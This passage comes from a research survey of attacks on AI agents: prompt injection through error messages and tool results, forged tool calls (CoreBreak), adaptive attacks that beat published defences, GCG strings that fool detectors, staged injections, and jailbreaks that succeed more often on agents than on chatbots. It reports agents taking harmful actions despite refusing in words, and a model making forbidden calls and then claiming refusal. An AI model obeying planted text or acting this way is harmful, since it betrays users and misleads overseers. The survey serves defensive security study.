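A likely explanation for these differences is that a reply to the agent's own failed request looks like information it needs to finish the job. An agent can ignore a strange paragraph in a document and still repair the test, but it can't repair much if it ignores error messages. Style can't explain the differences, although Ye and colleagues found that it strongly affects which speaker a model attributes text to.

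The attacks succeeded less often against commercial agents. On the Python application, they succeeded in 61.3% of trials against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code, compared with 84.7% and 98.0% for the same models in a basic research agent. Attempts to change a file's permissions and to add a key that would let the attacker log in failed completely on both products.

Much of this resistance depended on the wording. When Fu and colleagues replaced explicit commands with vaguer language about diagnosis and repair, the success rate of the permissions attack rose from 0% to 46.7% on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code. The login-key attack rose from 0% to 33.3% and 40.0%, respectively. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but a rise from zero successes to five or more is hard to attribute to chance.

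The endless-repetition attack does harm by using up tokens, even if no data is stolen. The attacker told the agent to expect 99 failures before a success. Successful attacks used 12 million tokens on average, about 2,000 times as many as the normal task.

Fu and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the agent's instructions. A general warning about unsafe advice left the attack success rate at 94.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. A strict list of forbidden actions cut the rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of similar legitimate requests. The models in this study are small or no longer current, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

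### CoreBreak: tool calls that no model made

The GitHub and CARI attacks all require the attacker to persuade a model. CoreBreak, a group of flaws that Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, removes that step. In the affected products, the software that runs tool calls didn't properly check that the calls had come from the model.

AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's AgentCore service. If a customer's request ended with a block of data shaped like a tool call, the service could run the named tool without going through the model. The attacker had to be logged in and could reach only the tools set up for that agent. By July 31, AWS had changed the service to reject such blocks at the end of a request.

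Forged turn markers also imitate structure, but they work only if the model treats them as real. Here the software parsed the imitation as real structure, so trained refusal and the instruction hierarchy were never involved.

Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, can pause before a sensitive action until a person confirms it. An attacker who could insert events into the session's history could forge that confirmation, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The framework didn't check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, or whether its arguments matched the original call. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

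Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, had a flaw in its software for connecting Codex to tools outside a sandbox. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the software accepted requests from any program whose command line contained the path of an approved script. A malicious package already running inside the sandbox could put that path in its command line and then look up secrets outside the sandbox. *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, describes the same flaw in Vercel's software for another coding agent, OpenCode.

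Vercel's fix for Codex addresses the cause by accepting a request only if the software has just detected the model making a call with the same tool name and input. Each call authorises only one request.

Deleting forged tool calls is easier to get wrong. Rapid7 describes a framework that checked the end of the conversation for them, but chose where to look before it finished cleaning up the messages. If the cleanup removed the last message, an earlier message with a forged call became the last one, and the framework ran the tool.

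trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a post on a security blog, found no public evidence that anyone had used the CoreBreak flaws in a real attack. It also points out that Amazon's repair doesn't cover Strands, the company's open-source kit for building agents. Strands still runs a tool call that it finds at the end of the message history, and its documentation tells developers to treat that history as trusted. Anyone who passes a stranger's data into it unchecked recreates the flaw.

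### Failures of the model and of the software

A model that never obeyed planted text would have prevented the credential thefts through GitHub comments and the harm from false error messages. It would have made no difference to CoreBreak or to the debugging page that IBM's team found, because those failures were entirely in the software and no model took part in the decision.

Friendly Fire is partly a failure of the agent's judgement. The README's recommendation fit the user's request, so a rule against following third-party instructions wouldn't clearly have applied. A competent human reviewer would still have hesitated to run an unknown program from the code under review. The software was also at fault, because its approval step let the program run.

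Better software could also have limited the damage from several of the model's mistakes. If Google's component had kept the credentials out of the agent's reach, a hijacked agent could not have posted them. Proper isolation would have kept IBM's testers from reaching other customers' code.

CARI is harder for the software to stop, because a coding agent has legitimate reasons to install packages, change files and contact the server. Blocking those actions would make the agent useless. Instead, the software would have to determine whose text prompted each action and whether that person had any authority over the files involved. Fu and colleagues suggest such a check but haven't built one.

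## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

Fu and colleagues haven't built their check, so nobody knows how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it. Researchers have tested many other defences against such adaptive attackers, who change their attacks to suit the defence, and most failed. Static tests only replay a fixed list of attacks, often written before the defence existed.

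### Twelve defences, one method

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Their attack success rate was above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

Each of their attacks repeatedly proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the scores to write a better text. Against agents, they mainly used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reads earlier attempts with feedback on each and writes new ones. A second model rates the attempts from 1 to 10 so that failed attempts can be ranked, as they are by AutoInject's judge. The search is limited to 800 queries but seldom needs that many.

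They ran it on 80 AgentDojo cases against seven of the defences. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt, like the delimiters and repeated requests that Chang and colleagues tried against forged markers. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers. MELON replaces the user's request with a request for a summary, runs the agent a second time, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

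| Defence | User tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | AgentDojo's fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
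| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a static test on that model would have made all seven defences look perfect. On Gemini, several defences did little to stop even the fixed attack.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences add no robustness. The Gemini results are consistent with this, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is hard to attribute to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to close such gaps.

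The other five defences did no better:

- Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo. The search reached 96%, far above the 21.9% that AutoInject managed on a small set of the hardest tasks.
- Circuit Breakers and RPO protect chatbots against jailbreaks. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 100% and 98% of cases.
- StruQ trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. The attack made it print a chosen phrase in every case tested.
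- Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. The attack got past it every time and still switched the main model to a different task.

Most published examples of successful attack texts are readable. Many present the attacker's action as a step that the user's task requires, which helps explain why repeating the user's request didn't stop them. Others are written to look like system messages. Against MELON, the search found text that has a different effect in the second run.

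The attacker in these tests had generous access. For example, when a classifier guarded the agent, the search received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt, which someone attacking by email would not see. Nasr and colleagues defend this as standard practice in security, where a defence has to withstand an attacker who knows its design. The rates they report therefore show that the defences can fail, but are weaker evidence of how often they fail in ordinary use.

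### What human attackers added

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 AgentDojo challenges. They typed the text that would appear in a tool result and watched the agent respond, without knowing whether a defence was in place. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

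The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of the defences, because the contest rewarded the shortest working text and people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without, but Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers.

### An earlier test with access to the weights

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already broken eight defences using a different kind of attacker, one who has the weights of both the agent and the defence. They tested agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 100 cases from InjecAgent.

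They adapted GCG by changing its target from an agreeing reply to the start of a call to the attacker's tool. When a detector screened the text, they searched for a string that would fool both models at once, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}.$$

The first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the tool, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to answer "safe". A fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the plain injections, compared with 1% of the optimised ones aimed at Vicuna and 10% of those aimed at Llama.

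Another defence paraphrases incoming text to break up attack strings found by search. On Llama, ordinary GCG strings succeeded against it in only 8% of cases, but strings adapted to survive paraphrasing succeeded in 54%. Adapted attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence on both agents. By contrast, plain injections had succeeded in only 9% of cases on Llama even without a defence.

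These strings control only the agent's first step. In InjecAgent's data-theft cases, they helped much less with the second step, sending the data out. Zhan and colleagues didn't test defences in combination or measure how much they impaired ordinary tasks. The later search by Nasr's team needed only the system's responses, so an outsider without the model's weights could run it.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

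*SecAlign* (2024) treats resistance to injection as a preference that a model can learn. The training program takes an ordinary request with some data and plants an unrelated instruction in the data. In one example, the user wants a recipe for a dish, and the data consists of the word "omelette" followed by a question about yoga. The preferred response $y_w$ is the recipe, and the rejected response $y_l$ answers the question about yoga. If $x$ is the whole input, let

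$$m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

measure how much more likely the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is to give the answer $y$ than the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y_w) - m(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the recipe over the yoga answer by more than the original did. On a small Llama 3 model, this cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%.

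The method worked badly on a larger agent. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, which then completed 6.2% of AgentDojo's user tasks, down from 59.8%. No injections succeeded, but an agent that completes so few tasks is easy to protect. One cause was that the training program had nearly always put the planted instruction last, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's request.

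Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions first instead, and uses the original model's own answers as training examples. The resulting model completed 84.5% of user tasks, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 1.9% of cases, down from 14.7%. (The rise in completed tasks is peculiar to this Llama model, which had often failed to produce a working tool call. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same training cost about two points.)

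The method assumes that the user means well, that the software labels every outside text correctly, and that such text cannot break out of its label. The tokenizer setting that stops typed markers from becoming reserved tokens is meant to ensure the last of these. Even when all three assumptions hold, Chen and colleagues found that GCG succeeded against the 70B model in 47.1% of cases in a test without tools, and they state that strong adaptive attacks defeat the method. In the tests by Nasr's team, the training raised the median number of queries before a first success from 14 to 37, a real but small increase in the attacker's work.

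### Detecting planted text with a classifier

A classifier can help only if planted text looks different from ordinary text. Some of the texts that got past the detectors read like routine office procedures. A classifier without information about the company can't distinguish real procedures from fake ones, and flagging all of them would block a lot of legitimate email.

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed barely half as many user tasks with Protect AI or PIGuard as it did without these detectors. PIGuard was the hardest detector to beat, but nobody knows how much of that resistance would remain if its developers tuned it to a tolerable number of false alarms. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off when its new classifier for Fable 5 flagged harmless coding requests more often. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

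### CaMeL: limiting what untrusted text can cause

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between two language models and an ordinary program, the interpreter. The planning model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. The reading model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and records where every value came from and who may read it.

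Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send the quarterly report to a client, at the address given in the client's latest email. The planning model might write:

```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="client")
address = ask_reader("What is the client's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An attacker has planted two things in the email: an instruction to forward the whole inbox, and a false address for the client.

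The interpreter fetches the email and passes it to the reading model, which may treat everything in it as genuine, including the planted instruction to forward the inbox. The reading model has no tools, so it can't forward anything. It can only return an answer, which the interpreter stores under the name "address". The planning model wrote the plan before anyone opened the email, and the plan has no step that forwards the inbox, so the planted instruction has no effect.

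The false address gets through as a value, and the plan's next step is to send a report to it. Before the call, the interpreter checks a security policy, a short Python function. The interpreter blocks the call because the address came from an outsider's email and the attacker isn't allowed to read the report.

The same policy would block the real client's address if nobody had listed the client as a permitted reader. This is one reason CaMeL completes fewer tasks. In the 2025 paper, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on other models and reports that utility collapsed when the policies were on. On the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the policies off, and none succeeded with them on. Separating the two models is therefore not enough, and someone has to write policies that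 are strict without stopping ordinary work.

CaMeL also leaves some attacks uncovered:

- The attacker can still supply false information. If the plan says to do one thing when an invoice is overdue and another when it isn't, a forged date selects the branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering.
- A user may ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file. With policies off, one planning model handled this by writing a loop that carried out whatever the file said, which handed control back to the attacker.
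- When a policy makes a step fail and the system tries again, the pattern of failures can reveal private information.
- *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that several permitted transfers can combine into a harmful one. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks.

Nasr's team did not test CaMeL because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent's plan doesn't depend on the planted text. This counts in CaMeL's favour, but it also means CaMeL has no score comparable to those in the table. A fair test would need tasks in which the agent must read something before it can decide what to do next.

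### Staged injections in long tasks

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, studied tasks of this kind on Claude Code and Codex. In one, the agent had to process refunds for a shop. Without the attack, it issued two refunds and correctly noted that a third order had already been refunded. In the attacked run, the reply to the first refund included a false notice that the earlier payment had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, which matched, and three steps later it paid $3,612.59 a second time. The rest of its report was complete.

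The notice worked as a false fact rather than an open command, so a model trained to ignore instructions in data might not ignore it. Liu and colleagues call such attacks staged, meaning that the planted text fits the task, works through at least two connected steps and lets the main job continue.

A program proposed each attack after studying a complete harmless run of the same task. It could learn from failures between runs, but the planted text stayed fixed once a run began. The researchers confirmed 479 successful attacks across eight kinds of work. They kept only successes, so the count shows that such attacks are possible on many tasks but is not a success rate.

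They also built an auditor that examines each consequential action just before it happens. It breaks the action into parts, such as the payee and the amount, and asks a language model what supplied each part and what prompted the decision. Ordinary code then checks that the passages the model cites exist. Using Claude Sonnet 5, the auditor caught 86% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the harmless ones. The best competing auditor caught 44% to 47% and wrongly blocked 16% to 33%.

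If the errors were independent, an agent taking three consequential actions per harmless run would still be wrongly blocked at least once in about a fifth of those runs. The auditor also reads the attacker's text, but Liu and colleagues exclude attacks aimed at the auditor. The auditor's 86% is therefore the kind of figure that fell in the tests by Nasr's team.

### The rates that developers publish

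AI companies now publish prompt-injection rates for their own models. The figures below are for models released earlier in 2026, not for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
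| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text from tools | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, took the Fable 5 figure from that model's system card and says the attacker adapted. The GPT-5.6 rate comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, an attacking model trained through self-play. When GPT-Red wrote in the user's place, about 0.05% of its attacks succeeded.

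An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts, but it can't be calculated from the success rate per attempt alone. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would give a $1-(1-0.178)^8 \approx 79\%$ chance of at least one success. In the test, reaching that level took 200 attempts. The safeguards must therefore fail quickly in some scenarios and withstand many attempts in others. A low average rate per attempt can also include a few scenarios in which the safeguards fail almost every time.

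The setting matters just as much. Opus 4.6 never failed in the coding test but usually failed in the graphical one. Safeguards outside the model cut the failure rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60. A company that reports coding results with safeguards on will look far safer than one that reports browsing results with them off, even if the models are equally robust.

Companies also choose their own attacks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and reported a robustness score (higher is better). But a model can stop every known attack and still fail against most searches, as GPT-5 Mini's results show. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks come from the user, so this doesn't establish that the model resists attacks from web pages.

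External benchmarks avoid part of this problem by giving every model the same test. On a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

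## Agent attacks and single-turn jailbreaks compared

Published attack success rates differ so much between coding, browsing and chat that a result from one setting is a poor guide to another. Several research groups have measured the difference directly by giving the same model similar harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. The attacker in these tests is the user, who often makes the request without a jailbreak. Most studies found that the model complied more often as an agent, but few of the comparisons were completely fair.

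### The first comparisons

*AgentHarm* (2024) is a benchmark of harmful tasks that each require an agent to use two to eight different tools. The tools are harmless stand-ins, and 30% of the tasks are private to keep them out of training data. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% on the benchmark without a jailbreak. The model was tested as an agent, so the score doesn't show whether it would have refused as a chatbot.

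*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared chat requests with agent tasks on models from 2024. Its benchmark, BrowserART, pairs each of 100 harmful browser-agent tasks with a chat request that has the same aim. For example, where the chat request asked for an email that tricks someone into revealing their social security number, the browser version added an address and told the agent to write to it. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the chat requests but attempted 74% of the browser tasks. Agents using Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted far fewer of the browser tasks, 11% and 10%.

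Jailbreaks developed for chatbots also worked on these agents. One fixed GCG suffix raised GPT-4o's rate from 74% to 89%, and rewriting the requests by hand raised it to 98%. Rewriting them by hand also raised o1-preview's rate from 13% to 63%. Some agents apologised and said they couldn't help, which would have been a chatbot's whole response, but then clicked the button anyway.

Other early studies found similar gaps. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a web agent that, according to the survey, went along with 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model refused on its own. The paper attributes the gap to several differences between the two set-ups. The survey also reports that wrapping a model in a coding agent raised jailbreak success by a factor of 1.6 on average.

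### GPT-OSS-20B alone and inside an agent

*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with 38 harmful requests that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refused when asked directly. An attacking model rewrote each request over four rounds, using the target's replies to improve it. The rewritten requests got maximally harmful answers in 15 of the 38 cases (39.5%).

The researchers then built a sales-analysis assistant from six cooperating agents, recorded the 29 model calls in one session, and inserted the 15 successful prompts at these calls. On average, the prompts worked 57% of the time as user messages, 42% as model messages and 40% as tool results.

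The gap between the 57% and the 39.5% does not show that the agent was easier to attack. The researchers chose the 15 prompts because each had already worked once on the model alone, whereas the 39.5% counts all 38 requests. Some of the 15 would probably have failed on a second try against the model alone, but the paper does not report rerunning them.

A further experiment gives better evidence that agents have weaknesses that the model alone lacks. Wicaksono and colleagues took 15 of the 23 requests that had resisted the original search and searched again at each of the 29 points, this time showing the attacking model the agent's full context. The average success rate was 46% at points that involved a tool call and 37% elsewhere. The agent search had five rounds instead of four, and the researchers did not run a second search on the model alone for these requests. But all of the requests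 had resisted the first search, so a success rate of around 40% at a typical point seems too high for one extra round to explain.

These successes were also unstable. A successful prompt typically lost 50% to 80% of its effectiveness when the researchers reused it at the same point. Success always meant that the model produced harmful text, not that it took a harmful action. The model was also tested in a single application and ran with little reasoning.

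### Tools, length or wording

An agent's input differs from a chatbot's in at least three ways: it describes tools, it is usually longer, and the request is often worded differently.

Context length is the easiest of these explanations to rule out as the main cause. Kumar and colleagues put about 25,000 tokens of a web page before each chat request, and compliance rose only for Gemini 1.5. Wicaksono and colleagues found no linear relation between success and length across contexts of 2,000 to 5,500 tokens. Neither test covers an agent that has worked for hours and accumulated a far longer history.

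Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also controlled for length in *Tool Specifications Matter*, then examined the parts of the agent's prompt separately. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. To find the cause, the researchers measured an internal signal that normally accompanies refusal and checked how well it separated harmful requests from harmless rewrites, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

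| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot prompt | 0.927 |
| Chatbot prompt padded to an agent's length | 0.916 |
| Role description added | 0.933 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 |
| Tool specifications added | 0.740 |
| Same specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| Specifications in the original format, with nonsense words | 0.776 |

The additions are cumulative, and the largest drop comes with the tool specifications, which programmers normally write in JSON, a structured format. Putting the same information in plain text removes most of the loss, while nonsense in JSON does nearly as much damage as real tool specifications. Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to associate JSON with taking action. Their component tests measured the internal signal rather than refusals, but they also built a safeguard that judges each request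 using plain-text tool descriptions. It raised the average refusal rate across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%.

The best-controlled study of behaviour is *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026). It left AgentHarm's harmful requests unchanged and varied the instructions and tools around them. The table shows how often eight open models refused.

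| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
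| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling a model that it is an agent made little difference. Refusals fell once the model could see the tools, even though it was told to answer in ordinary prose, and fell further when it was told to act. However, the measure also changed when the tools were added. A guard model judged the text in the first two columns, while a program looked for harmful tool calls in the other two. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the gap. They also switched off reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to models that reason before acting.

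These results seem to conflict with a control in which Kumar and colleagues gave models dummy tools and the browser version of each request, but no browser. The models refused about as often as they did in chat. However, Kumar and colleagues tested different models, which they thought had received safety training for tool calls. For GPT-4o, then, no single one of tools, rewording or length was enough to explain the gap, which must come from some combination of them or from another part of the browser set-up.

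The effect of wording is harder to isolate. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote each harmful request in three versions: for chat, for a model with tools, and for a model with tools under jailbreak-style pressure. The tool versions named specific tools, so the wording and the setting changed together. In the tool version without pressure, models made unsafe tool calls for between 10% (Command R) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they refused in chat. Pressure raised Qwen3-14B's figure to 66% but did not change the figures for Command R and Llama-3.1-70B.

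That way of counting can mislead because it leaves out requests that a model answered in chat but didn't act on. Of all the harmful requests, Mistral-7B failed to refuse 56.5% in chat but made an unsafe tool call on 35.4%. The figures were 33.3% and 11.2% for Command R, and 36.7% and 17.2% for Gemma 3. Only Qwen3-14B (24.7% and 54.4%) and Llama-3.1-70B (24.0% and 28.9%) did worse with tools. The two measures aren't equivalent, since a chat reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless. Command R seldom called any tool, but every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. The study still shows that refusals in chat often don't carry over to tool use, which is a weaker finding than that agents are more dangerous overall.

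The developer's wording had a clearer effect than the user's. A system prompt with explicit safety reminders cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% on Gemma 3, and from 63% to 39% on Qwen3-14B. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) likewise found that changing the system prompt shifted the rate of safe tool use by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model, in six frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

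Cartagena and Teixeira compared what a model wrote with what it did in the same run, so their study does not compare agents with chatbots. Even with safety reminders, models made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message in 219 runs. In most scenarios, any call to a tool that could read sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model that opened a file, saw what it contained and declined to share it would therefore count as a failure, although many people would consider this much less serious than a leak.

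### What the model still registers

Rodríguez and colleagues found little evidence that models comply as agents because they no longer detect that a request is harmful. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations in chat could still separate harmful from harmless requests when the models had tools, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

At the same measured level of harmfulness, a model with tools was less likely to refuse a request than a model in chat. The gap was widest for the third of requests that measured as least harmful, where refusal was 43 to 98 points higher in chat. Retokenising text had a similar effect in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, where it preserved the meaning but weakened the signal for refusal.

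Refusals were also easier to break when the model had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues chose requests that a model refused both with tools and in chat, then ran GCG for up to 40 steps. On Llama-3.1-70B, GCG broke all of the refusals with tools and none in chat. On Qwen3-32B, it broke 92% with tools and 8% in chat. Gemma-4-31B was the most resistant of the larger models, at 25% and 0%. Judging by the percentages, each model was probably tested on about a dozen requests or fewer. The search also had a different target text in each setting, and the start of a tool call may be easier to produce than the agreeing sentence targeted in chat.

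GCG did poorly on agents in AgentDojo, where its usual target output doesn't match the exact tool call the attacker needs. In the attacks considered here, the user openly asks for the harmful action, so the string has to prevent a refusal but doesn't also have to redirect the agent from someone else's task.

### Multi-turn attacks on chatbots

An attack is multi-turn if the attacker sends several messages, and agentic if the target uses tools in a loop. An agent may take 50 actions after one message, while a conversation with a chatbot can last hours without any tool use. Each invented dialogue in ChatInject is a single planted text that only looks like several turns.

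*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, Nature Communications, 2026) studies multi-turn attacks on chatbots. The researchers told four reasoning models to extract harmful information from nine other models in ten-turn conversations. The attacking models planned their own approach, usually with flattery and claims of an educational purpose. The targets had no tools, so despite the title, the study doesn't measure how vulnerable agents are.

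Its success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one conversation produced a maximally harmful answer. Each request had 36 conversations, one for every pairing of attacker and target. If those conversations were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 9.4% per conversation would be enough to reach that figure, because $1-(1-0.094)^{36}\approx 97\%$.

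Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful answer to 2.86% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. When the researchers put the requests directly to the targets, the highest rate was 4.28%, but a single direct question is a weak control for four conversations of ten turns. In a more informative control, the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it replies, and only four of 900 responses reached the maximum score. Extra turns alone therefore don't explain the result, and the attacker's ability matters a great deal.

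### The exploits side by side

The table compares the main kinds of exploit. "Outsider" means someone who can write text that the agent reads but can't give it orders.

| Exploit | Attacker | What they control | Success | Feedback | Safeguard that fails | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn jailbreak of a chatbot | User | One whole message | Forbidden answer | Full reply | Trained refusal | Harmful information |
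| Multi-turn jailbreak of a chatbot | User, or a model working for them | Every user message | Forbidden answer in any turn | Every reply | Trained refusal | Harmful information |
| Jailbreak of an agent | User | Requests, and often memory and tool settings | Harmful task completed | All of the agent's work | Trained refusal, guard classifier | Fraud or break-ins against others |
| Searched string in a tool result | Outsider | Part of one tool result | Correct tool call | Whether the action happened, usually on a copy | Instruction hierarchy | Stolen money or data |
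| Forged turn markers | Outsider | Part of one tool result | Attacker's tool call | Often none, if the template is known | Instruction hierarchy | Stolen money or data |
| Altered spelling or flip tokens | User or outsider | Characters | Guard's verdict changes | Verdict or score, usually on a copy | Guard classifier | Lets another attack through |
| Refusal trigger | Outsider | Text the agent reads | Agent stops | Whether it replies | Guard classifier, by blocking harmless work | Lost service, missed malware |
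| Encrypted or invisible instruction | Outsider | Web page, email or calendar entry | Agent decodes and obeys it | Data reaching the attacker | Filter on incoming text, instruction hierarchy | Stolen data |
| Misleading text in a work task | Outsider | Bug report, README or error message | Harmful step taken as part of the job | Public comments or server requests | Instruction hierarchy, tool limits | Stolen credentials, malware |
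| Forged tool call | Customer or outsider | Message data or history | Software runs the call | Result of the call | Check on where the call came from | Unauthorised actions |

Someone jailbreaking a chatbot controls the whole message and sees the whole reply. An outsider attacking an agent usually controls much less of the input and sees much less of the output, but can use the victim's permissions. The request an attacker plants for an agent may be entirely ordinary, so trained refusal is the main barrier only in the three jailbreak rows.

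### Many harmful answers or one exact action

What counts as success also affects how an attacker can search for a string. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, give a probabilistic account of this. Let $p(y \mid x,s)$ be the probability that a model produces output $y$ from input $x$ with attack string $s$, and let $\psi(y)$ be how harmful that output is. The attacker would like to maximise the expected harmfulness,

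$$\mathbb{E}[\psi(Y)] = \sum_y p(y \mid x,s)\,\psi(y).$$

GCG does something simpler, which is to choose one target output in advance and make it more likely. The two approaches are connected. The gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[\psi]$ is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[\psi]$ divided by $\mathbb{E}[\psi]$, and the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. Putting these together gives

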